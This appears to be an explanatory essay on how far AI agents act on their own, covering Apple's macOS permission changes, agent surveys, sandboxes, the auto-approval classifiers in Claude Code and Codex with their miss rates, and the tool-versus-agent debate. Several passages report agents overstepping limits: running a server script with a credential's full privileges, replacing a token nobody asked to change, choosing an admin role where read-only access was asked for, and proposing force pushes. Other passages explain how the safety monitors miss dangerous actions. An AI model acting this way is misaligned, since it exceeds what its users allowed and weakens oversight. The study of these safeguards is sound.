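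Takeover and stop buttons work after the assistant has started. Taking over is harder than stopping, because Priya has to know what the assistant has already done. If it has paid Maria but not yet emailed her, a clerk who restarts the task could pay her twice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list smooth handovers as an unsolved design problem.

Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of the 30 products. Four others had none, despite running autonomously, and some business platforms let a customer stop agents only all at once or by withdrawing the deployment. Five products had a "watch mode" that lets the user follow critical actions as they happen.

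### Apple's permission screens

The developer of an agent decides whether to include any of these controls, whereas the company that makes an operating system writes its permission screens and applies them to every app, regardless of the developer's choices.

On October 2, 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that lets an app bypass many privacy protections. Apple had introduced the permission largely for backup programs, but wrote that some developers were now using it in ways that put users at risk and that more autonomous agents would make the problem worse. According to TechRadar's *Apple will start limiting Mac disk access for developers*, the likely trigger was a report that Meta's Muse agent had accessed a user's messages. A Meta spokesman replied that the access was "entirely opt-in". Apple's position was that opting in is not enough if people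 don't understand what they are agreeing to. It promised that users would be able to "make informed decisions about their own data and privacy", according to the announcement quoted in Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026).

The changes appeared in November in a test version of macOS 27.3. Until then, one setting had allowed an app to read and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps (International Business Times, *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*). Apple told developers it was splitting this setting in two (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *System & App Protection Override*). "Accessibility" is for assistive technology, and "System & App Protection Override" is for apps that need to get past certain protections to control other apps.

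With the override setting, a user can let an agent work with Mail but not Messages, which reduces its agency. The user can also make an app ask every time it needs access, which reduces its autonomy. An indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another, but it doesn't block anything. Apple has kept Full Disk Access, but with clearer warnings and encouragement to share particular folders instead. These changes apply only to new requests, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026), so an agent that already had broad access keeps it until the user removes it.

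Tsai, who develops Mac software, could not work out how Apple's note matched the actual screens. According to the note, users would select the requesting app from a list, but he found only a plus button. He had expected one setting to cover reading data and the other to cover control, yet the Accessibility screen still had a warning that apps could "control apps as if they were you". He also noticed that an agent without Full Disk Access could reach some of the same data by controlling the apps that hold it. If an experienced developer can't tell what a permission allows, most users probably can't make the informed decision Apple wants from them.

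Other developers objected that the available permissions are too broad. The German site iFun, in *macOS 27.3* (2026), gives the example of a file search program that may only need to know where files are but has to request much wider access. An app that only reads window titles may need permission to record the screen, and even a careful user cannot grant it less. Developers asked for permissions that cover reading alone or that expire after a set time.

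The number of interruptions also drew complaints. Tsai quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who wrote that people had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work without "constant babysitting", and that Apple had responded by adding new ones. Steinberger said he could not leave an agent to build apps unattended even on a computer with no data to protect.

Some testers turned the new features off with typed commands. The next test version removed some of the switches they had used, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*. Apple evidently wants users to control what they choose on these screens, but not whether they see them. That is a reasonable way to protect people from hasty decisions, but it prevents Steinberger from accepting the risk on an empty machine.

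### Autonomy levels in 30 products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, applies the five levels to products on sale at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues grouped the products by how people mainly use them.

| Type of product | Number | Usual levels | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1–3 for assistants that take turns with the user | The user sends a message and waits for the reply |
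| Browser | 5 | 4–5 | The user sets a task and has little chance to intervene |
| Enterprise | 13 | 1–2 while someone designs the agent, 3–5 once deployed | Staff configure the agent, then an event such as a new email starts it |

The ranges don't show how much a single product can vary. Claude Code counts as a chat product because programmers type messages to it in a terminal, but it covers levels 1 to 4. It behaves much like a simple chatbot in plan mode, but takes many steps without asking when automatic approval is on. Staufer and colleagues also contrast regular chat, at level 1, with "deep research" modes, at levels 3 to 5, which users may start from the same window.

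Staufer and colleagues assigned the levels from public information, including documentation, websites, demos and published papers. They created accounts to look at the interfaces where they could, but they did not test how the agents behaved. Seven of them each covered certain kinds of information for all the products, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries and settled them by discussion. This suggests they read the documents consistently, but it isn't evidence that the documents are accurate. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

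There is often little public information about these agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the products operate at frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those have any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. For platforms where customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable version a customer could readily set up, so the agents businesses actually run may be less autonomous.

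Developers choose the interface and the level of autonomy together, to suit a job, so the table does not show that chat windows keep autonomy low or that browser interfaces raise it. A company buys a workflow agent so that nobody has to attend to each incoming email. It would want high autonomy whether its staff set up the agent with a form or in a chat.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the levels describe the user's role and the controls on the screen are some of the evidence for that role. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, gets a high rating partly because its users cannot intervene while it works. The survey also left out simple chatbots and anything else that always waits for its user, because it included only products that could reach at least level 2 and make three tool calls on their own.

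The survey gives better support to the claim that the model does not determine autonomy. Nearly all the products run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, yet their ratings cover the whole scale. Breeze and ChatGPT Agent both use only OpenAI's models, but Breeze's automatically triggered agents are rated higher than ChatGPT Agent. The comparison is not exact, because models within a family differ. Kevin Feng also co-wrote both the scale and the survey, so the survey applies the scale but does not test it independently.

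Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose measuring autonomy by experiment instead. An evaluator would first run the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If its success rate fell below a threshold T, the evaluator would allow approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reached T. The least involvement needed to reach T would determine the agent's level of autonomy. They suggest that an outside body could use such evidence to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool.

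This procedure would rely on observed behaviour instead of promises in documents, but it would also give a weaker model a lower autonomy rating because it needs more help. Capability would then affect a measure that was supposed to exclude it. To find the effect of the screen itself, researchers would need to keep the model, tools and tasks the same, randomly assign users to different screens, and record what the agent did and how often users changed what it did.

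## The view that agents should have wide access, with each action checked automatically

Supporters of wide access think that as agents take on longer and more varied work, developers won't be able to foresee every tool an agent will need, and users will stop reading permission prompts. These supporters would give an agent a general interface, such as a command line or a code interpreter (a program that runs whatever code the model writes), and have software check each action.

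Suppose Priya learns that one batch of lamps her shop sold has a faulty switch. She asks the assistant how many buyers have complained and how much the shop has refunded them. If the assistant's only relevant tool looks up one order at a time, it may need hundreds of calls and has to keep count itself. With a command line and read access to the shop's records, it can write a few lines of code that match orders to complaints and add up the refunds. Nobody has to build and maintain a tool for a question Priya may ask only once.

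### Terminal agents and narrow tools

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested this idea on 729 office tasks across three business platforms. One agent used the tools in a publicly available MCP server for each platform. Another had a command-line terminal and wrote its own requests to the platform's API. With four models, the terminal agents completed 73% to 79% of the tasks, and the tool-using agents completed 33% to 39%. Agents that worked through a web browser did about as well as the terminal agents with three of the models, but cost two to eight times as much to run.

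One task was to order an iPad Pro. The tool-using agent found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering, so it created a support ticket instead and failed the task. The terminal agent made formatting mistakes and sent requests to the wrong addresses, then corrected both and placed the order.

Missing tools explain a lot of the gap. On the ServiceNow platform, 210 of the 330 tasks required something that none of the server's 83 tools could do. On the tasks that every type of agent could attempt, Bechard and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still completed 73% with the terminal and 52% with the tools. They attribute much of the remaining difference to narrow schemas. For example, a tool for creating a record might accept a handful of fields while the platform's API accepts dozens.

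They then replaced each platform's tools with a single one, api_call, which can send any request to that platform's API. With this tool and no terminal, Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with a terminal. The results support broad access to the API more than they support command lines. A developer could add an automatic check behind api_call, but it would be harder to write than the shop's 50-dollar check because it would have to determine what an arbitrary request does.

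Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs. CLI*, tested the effect of the interface's form alone by generating a command for every MCP tool, so that both interfaces offered the same operations. On 50 long tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with commands when it had to search large amounts of data (about 18% of tasks against 9%) and better with MCP on lighter work (12% against 7%). The newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well with either. Zechner (2025), in *MCP vs CLI*, also found little difference in 120 runs on three programming tasks. He still recommends a command-line tool when the agent already has a terminal, because the output of one command can go straight into another.

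Combining commands can introduce errors. For example, if the first command starts adding a header line to its output, the second may count that line as a record. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) gives this example and raises the more serious concern that a command line grants full capability by default, while an MCP server offers only the operations someone has declared.

Bechard and colleagues accept that typed tools make permissions and auditing easier, but they would limit the agent's credential, the account or key it logs in with. A list of approved commands is a weak limit, because one permitted download command can reach the whole API. An account that can only read records cannot change them, whatever command the agent types. They also found that narrow tools can be less restrictive than they look. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the tool-using agent had no tool for the data it needed, so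 it created a script on the server and ran it with the credential's full privileges.

On tasks that required only looking something up, the terminal agents attempted unrequested changes slightly more often than the tool-using agents, in 9 of 465 runs compared with 2 of 466. In one task the user wanted to see the access token for a news feed, and agents running on three of the four models tried to replace the token. Bechard and colleagues ran no adversarial tests, and they do not regard their results as evidence that terminal agents are ready to work unsupervised.

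### Sandboxes

The first replacement for narrow tools is a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and it can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that controls which connections are allowed. The same limits apply to any program that the agent's commands start, so the agent cannot escape them by putting a forbidden command in a script.

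A sandbox also reduces interruptions, because actions inside it need no approval. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

But a sandbox allows bad actions as well as good ones inside its limits. If an agent may edit a project's files, it may also delete a week of unsaved changes to them. Useful work also often requires actions outside those limits, such as publishing finished code. Approving a network address allows everything the service at that address can do. Anthropic let its desktop agent Cowork contact the company's own API, which the product needed, and discovered that the same address could be used to upload files to other people's accounts.

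### One command through Claude Code's auto mode

The second replacement is a classifier, a model that judges whether each action should go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this in March 2026 as a middle option between approving every action by hand and turning off the checks. Auto mode became the default on most subscription plans in August.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude to clean up their pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code. Claude tidies the changes and then proposes a force push, which overwrites the version on the shared server and can destroy other people's work.

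According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first compares the command with the user's permission rules. If a rule denies force pushes, Claude Code blocks the command. If a narrow rule allows this exact command, it normally runs without further checks. Auto mode ignores rules that would allow almost anything, such as one approving every command that starts with "python". Claude Code also automatically allows most read-only actions and edits in the working folder. This command matches no rule and is neither of those, so Claude Code sends it to the classifier.

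The classifier receives the user's messages, most of Claude's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something, or the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges a drawback. If Claude tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that name in a database or made it up.

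In the launch design, the classifier first made a quick decision to allow or block the action, and was instructed to block when in doubt. It reasoned through the decision only if the quick answer was to block. Force pushes are on the default list of actions to block, and the programmer did not ask for one, so the classifier should block it.

Claude receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way. The default rules would let it push the tidied changes to a new branch, a separate copy that leaves the old version intact. The programmer can also approve the original command, but the message must name the branch that Claude would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough.

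If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask. At launch Claude Code ended such runs, but now it withholds the action and Claude keeps working.

### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its programming agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after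 four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most commands, web requests and calls to outside tools | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other actions that would need a person's approval |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, most tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
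| After repeated refusals | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The Codex reviewer can check where a job's name came from, but it also reads material that might contain hostile text. Reviews are rare because the reviewer sits at the sandbox boundary. However, OpenAI's *Auto-review* cautions that the reviewer evaluates only actions that ask to cross that boundary, so it would not review the deletion of files that Codex already had permission to change.

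OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests. Almost all of those requests may have been harmless, so this figure measures convenience rather than accuracy. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted.

### The classifier's error rates

Anthropic published its first error rates for auto mode in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted something dangerous while trying to help, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

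Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. The quick first check on its own missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check removed most of those false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions.

The 17% figure is uncertain because the sample is small. With about nine misses out of 52, the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out any harm that nobody noticed.

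In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as having the user's consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

After Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave it more information about the code it was protecting. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which is some evidence of a general improvement. The 7% is not comparable with the earlier 17% because the two figures come from different sets of cases.

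### Harm in flagged sessions

Error rates on selected actions don't show whether auto mode leads to less harm in practice, so Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

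At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. About six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions per 10,000 would then be seriously harmful, even though auto mode had the lower percentage. Anthropic's article does not give the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode.

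Users also chose their own mode, and auto mode was still optional at the time. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, and some users do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. Sessions like his offer more chances for serious harm, which would make manual approval look worse. But auto-mode sessions may be longer and contain more actions, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

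Some of the difference may not come from the classifier. In manual mode, a broad rule can let a harmful command run without a prompt, whereas auto mode suspends such rules. The grading could also favour auto mode. The classifier's known weakness is mistaking a vague request for consent, and if the grading model makes the same mistake, it will count some of auto mode's harmful actions as requested.

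Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the comparison while announcing auto mode as the default. It also uses auto mode as the default for its own staff, so it bears some of the risk if the classifier fails. The same article reports a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, which avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode. The comparison of real sessions gives some reason to think auto mode is no worse than manual approval as people actually use it, but it does not show that the classifier caused the lower rate of harm.

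### Probabilities and rules

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected in March 2026 that AI-based protections are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted agents to run in a robust sandbox by default. In his 2025 talk *Living dangerously with Claude*, though, he said he got enormous value from agents with few restrictions, while also being deeply concerned about the risks.

The difference between a classifier and a rule in code matters most when an agent keeps trying. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, at least one of ten dangerous attempts will get through about 84% of the time (1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 0.84), whereas a rule that covers the action stops all ten. A return to manual approval would interrupt some of these runs before a dangerous action got through.

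Both companies accept the point. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning it can apply standards nobody knows how to write as code. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Another task might legitimately have required that role, but auto mode blocked the action because it gave far more access than the person had asked for.

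Supporters of classifiers also argue that rules are often much looser in practice than they look. A programmer tired of approving small scripts may allow every command that starts with "python". But a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs, so this rule permits almost everything, even though code enforces it perfectly. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had such a rule. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

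This is a good reply for a programmer's own computer, where the person annoyed by a rule can also loosen it. It is much weaker for the shop's 50-dollar limit, which Priya can't change no matter how many refunds she has to process.

Developers can combine fixed rules with a classifier. According to Vorwerck, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting whole folders, and let the classifier judge the rest. Anthropic also recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen. A user can write "don't push" in the conversation and the classifier will treat it as a limit, but that limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message.

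## The view that interface limits do not last

The shop can drop its 50-dollar limit on refunds whenever it wants. If the assistant is nearly always right, every refund that waits for a clerk takes staff time and annoys a customer, and a rival shop may let its own assistant pay at once. People who expect interface limits to loosen think that pressures like these will eventually outweigh advice about good design. Someone can make this prediction and still want the limits to hold.

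The argument is older than today's language models and grew out of a dispute about whether very capable AI would advise people or act for them.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticized a charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called "tool" AI. Here "tool" means a whole AI system that only gives advice, not a function that developers connect to a model.

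His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the advice. According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. By this definition, the refund assistant in the clerk's chat window is a tool, and the same model with access to refund(order_id, amount) is an agent.

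Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run that way. One objection was that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that it could recommend what to gather, and that its developers could drop particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. But if such measures are needed to stop people from adding the execution step, the tool design cannot keep AI in an advisory role by itself.

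Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute later that year. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion from 2023, reduces his reply to two main points: tool AI would be hard to build, and it isn't obvious that people should or will develop AGI this way. Tool AI would be hard to build because describing a plan is harder than it looks. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people may be unable to check whether the protein would work. The system also can't list every consequence of a plan, so its programmers have to specify which ones matter to the user. On the second point, a great deal of software already acts without asking, though people notice the programs that talk to them. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mix without first showing the driver a suggestion.

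In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote on the Open Philanthropy blog that he had once guessed that the tool-agent distinction explained why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the institute's fears. Getting to know the field changed his mind about what experts believed, but that left open whether tool AI was a good design.

### Advice that nobody checks

Suppose the assistant in the chat window recommends that Priya refund a customer 35 dollars. In her first month, she checks each recommendation against the order. After several hundred correct ones, she copies the amount into the payment system without looking. The assistant still has no access to the shop's money, and its interface has not changed. But its output now determines what customers receive, because Priya's judgement was the only limit on it and she has stopped checking.

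In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people check an adviser less the more they use and trust it. He applies this to Karnofsky's example of a route planner. The many drivers who follow its directions become "appendages" of the software, and together they can make traffic worse by each taking the route that looks best for one car. A driver who carefully checked the suggested route would probably find nothing wrong with it, because the harm comes from thousands of other drivers getting similar advice.

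Even an attentive user depends on a description that the system wrote, which might leave out a plan's main drawback or present the plan in the most attractive way. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a partial solution, which is to change what developers reward. Let q be the probability that a user follows some advice, v the value of the outcome if the user does, and v₀ the value if the user doesn't. A developer who trains the system to get good results rewards it for qv + (1 − q)v₀, which increases with q whenever v is greater than v₀. If v is 10 and v₀ is 0, a frank description that persuades 60% of users scores 6, and one that hides a drawback and persuades 95% scores 9.5. Drexler would reward the system for v alone. Both descriptions then score 10, so the system gains nothing by manipulating the user.

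It gains nothing by being frank either, so developers would need another way to reward honest descriptions. Drexler also expects that competition will often favour advisers that tell people what they want to hear. The method also doesn't help with Priya, who has stopped reading, so if the assistant makes an honest mistake about a refund, the customer gets the wrong amount.

### Whether acting makes a system more capable

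Karnofsky thought a tool that only advises could be extraordinarily useful. Gwern argues that a system able to act will generally do better, even at giving advice. An agent can choose to only communicate, so it can do whatever an adviser can. If it has enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well.

Gwern gives many examples from machine learning. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that people had never reached. Systems that choose their own training examples can also learn much faster. On one simple problem, the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), so an error rate of one in a thousand takes about ten examples instead of about a thousand. The gain comes from choosing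 only informative examples, as when someone finds a hidden number by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range.

Most of these examples concern how developers train a model or how it computes its answer, and have little to do with the interface people later use. A developer can let a model practise in a simulation and then give it a narrow job. AlphaGo, for example, learned by acting, but in a match it could only choose a legal move.

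The argument applies more directly when a system needs information during use. A refund assistant that can look up the courier's records will give better advice than one that sees only what Priya pastes in. This is a reason to let the assistant read more, though Priya could still handle the payments.

Wider access sometimes helps a great deal. In Bechard and colleagues' study, agents with a terminal completed about twice as many office tasks as agents limited to the available tools. But an agent benefits from extra options only if it chooses well among them, and current models sometimes don't. In Kamath and colleagues' study, shop and airline agents completed more tasks once code blocked the calls that broke policy.

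### Competition and the person in the loop

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law. Applied here, it says that if a person accounts for a fraction f of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/f times as fast. Suppose a refund takes the assistant one minute to prepare and Priya one minute to approve. Even an assistant that took no time would only double the shop's speed. Once the assistant needs only two seconds, Priya accounts for 97% of the time, and the shop can gain much more speed by removing her approval than by improving the assistant. Gwern expects some firms to remove the person even when the system is worse than a person in other respects, if it is fast or cheap enough.

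Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, by around 2007 the human players' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess is unusually favourable to this argument because every game produces a clear result that shows whether the person helped, whereas a shop may not learn for months that its assistant has been too strict with honest customers.

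Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and other circumstances may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." Phrased this way, the prediction is hard to refute, because any limit that survives could be one that hasn't been removed yet. By 2023 a participant in the forum discussion thought Gwern was winning. They credited Karnofsky with something like a forecast of generative AI, but noted that companies were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could.

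### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler has the most developed argument on the other side. He argues that people want particular results, such as a translated document or a spacecraft design, and that many specialized AI services, including one that develops new services, could together provide everything a single general agent could. People would then have little practical reason to build an agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals.

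To design a machine, for example, one component could talk with the client and another could turn the conversation into technical specifications. A third could generate, simulate and score designs, which people and other AI systems would then check further. Developers would optimize each component for its own task. Drexler argues that competition and stronger optimization would keep these components focused, because computing power spent on anything else makes a component less efficient.

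He also disputes that people are merely a source of delay. Amdahl's law covers only time, but in design work, finding out what the client wants is part of the task, so a process that leaves the client out produces a worse design.

Drexler agrees with Gwern that AI will take direct control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence and financial trading. But he expects people to keep control of strategy, where the stakes are higher and there is more time. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can scan them and pick one. The shop's owner could let the assistant handle small refunds in seconds and still decide the refund policy herself. Drexler doesn't discuss what happens if a person always picks the first option.

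He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together might start to behave like an agent nobody intended to build. He also concedes that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to develop, and he thinks someone probably will develop them unless others actively prevent it. He argues that the incentives to abandon limits are weaker than people assume, but he does not claim that the limits will hold without enforcement.

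The disagreement is hard to settle by looking at today's products. Claude Code chooses its own steps, so Gwern would call it an agent, but it also does bounded jobs that a user assigns, so it could count as one of Drexler's services. Usage data can show whether people loosen the limits they have, but that is a narrower question.

### Longer turns and broader permissions in Claude Code

In its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

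The increase was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that users were giving existing models less autonomy than the models could handle. Other possible causes include growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

Ordinary use changed much less. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. New users tend to be more cautious, so a stable median could hide longer turns among more experienced users.

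Anthropic compared users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. The experienced users had partly replaced approving actions in advance with intervening while Claude worked.

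This comparison does not prove that experience made people more permissive. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and warier users may have given up earlier. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some newcomers may not yet have found the setting to change that.

A separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built suggests that people supervise hard tasks less closely than easy ones. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, so the true figures may be lower.

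By June 2026 many programmers had also written broad permissions into their settings. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. It also found that 5% allowed any command at all and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the last two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one in the first case, and about half did in the second.

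The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

These figures are good evidence that people loosen limits when they can do so themselves and the prompts interrupt their own work, but they come from one company's programming product, where users can run tests and often undo mistakes. Anthropic published the June figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, so Anthropic has put back a limit that many users had removed, though in a form that interrupts them less.

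More people are also using such agents. In a later study, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. This growth does not by itself show that limits are loosening, because each new user could start with the strictest settings.

### Fixed workflows in deployed systems

Businesses that build agents for their staff and customers seem to have kept much tighter limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams whose agents were already serving real users, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots. Sixteen of the 20 used structured workflows. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies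 risks. It decides how to complete each task but cannot change the order or the goal.

Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints. The agent worked inside a sandbox, and automated tests checked any change before it reached the live system. Another team's agent recommends fixes for faults in a computer system, and engineers carry out the fixes. This arrangement is very close to the tool AI that Karnofsky proposed more than a decade earlier.

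Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and analysed the 86 whose systems were in production or pilots. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for many more steps. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that developers experiment with autonomy and then reduce it when they deploy a system, although the prototypes may also have been built for different kinds of work.

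The teams mostly gave reliability as their reason. A programming agent gets quick feedback because its code passes or fails tests. A team working on insurance may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. When there is no quick test, a team's best safeguard is often a person who checks the output.

Speed mattered less than Gwern's argument suggests. Two-thirds of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could work in the background. Some teams reported that agents taking several minutes were still ten times faster than people doing the same work. Amdahl's law still applies to these systems, but a business has little reason to remove a reviewer for speed when nobody needs the answer sooner. It might still remove the reviewer to save on wages.

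The percentages aren't reliable estimates for all agents. Pan and colleagues found the first teams through their professional contacts, and some companies didn't allow their staff to take part. The survey reached people who attend AI events and courses or follow the researchers' networks. Everyone described their own systems, without an outside audit.

The study's data also cover only April to November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. The data show that tight limits were common among these systems while the pressures Gwern describes were already present, but not whether the same teams kept those limits when much better models came out in 2026.

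### Turning an agent's behaviour into fixed code

One large system moved towards tighter limits over time. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's cloud network team handles tens of thousands of incidents a month, such as equipment faults. An agent investigates any new kind of incident. If the same solution keeps working, software gradually converts that solution into ordinary code.

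| How the incident is handled | What the model does | Tokens per run | Evidence required for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-led | Investigates freely within set bounds; a person approves any changes | 10,000–50,000 | At least 10 successful runs, no safety violations, the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs |
| Hybrid | Interprets or classifies information at certain steps | 1,000–5,000 | At least 50 successful runs, at least 99% consistent classifications, a person's review of the new code |
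| Fixed code | Nothing | 0 | None; this is the last stage |

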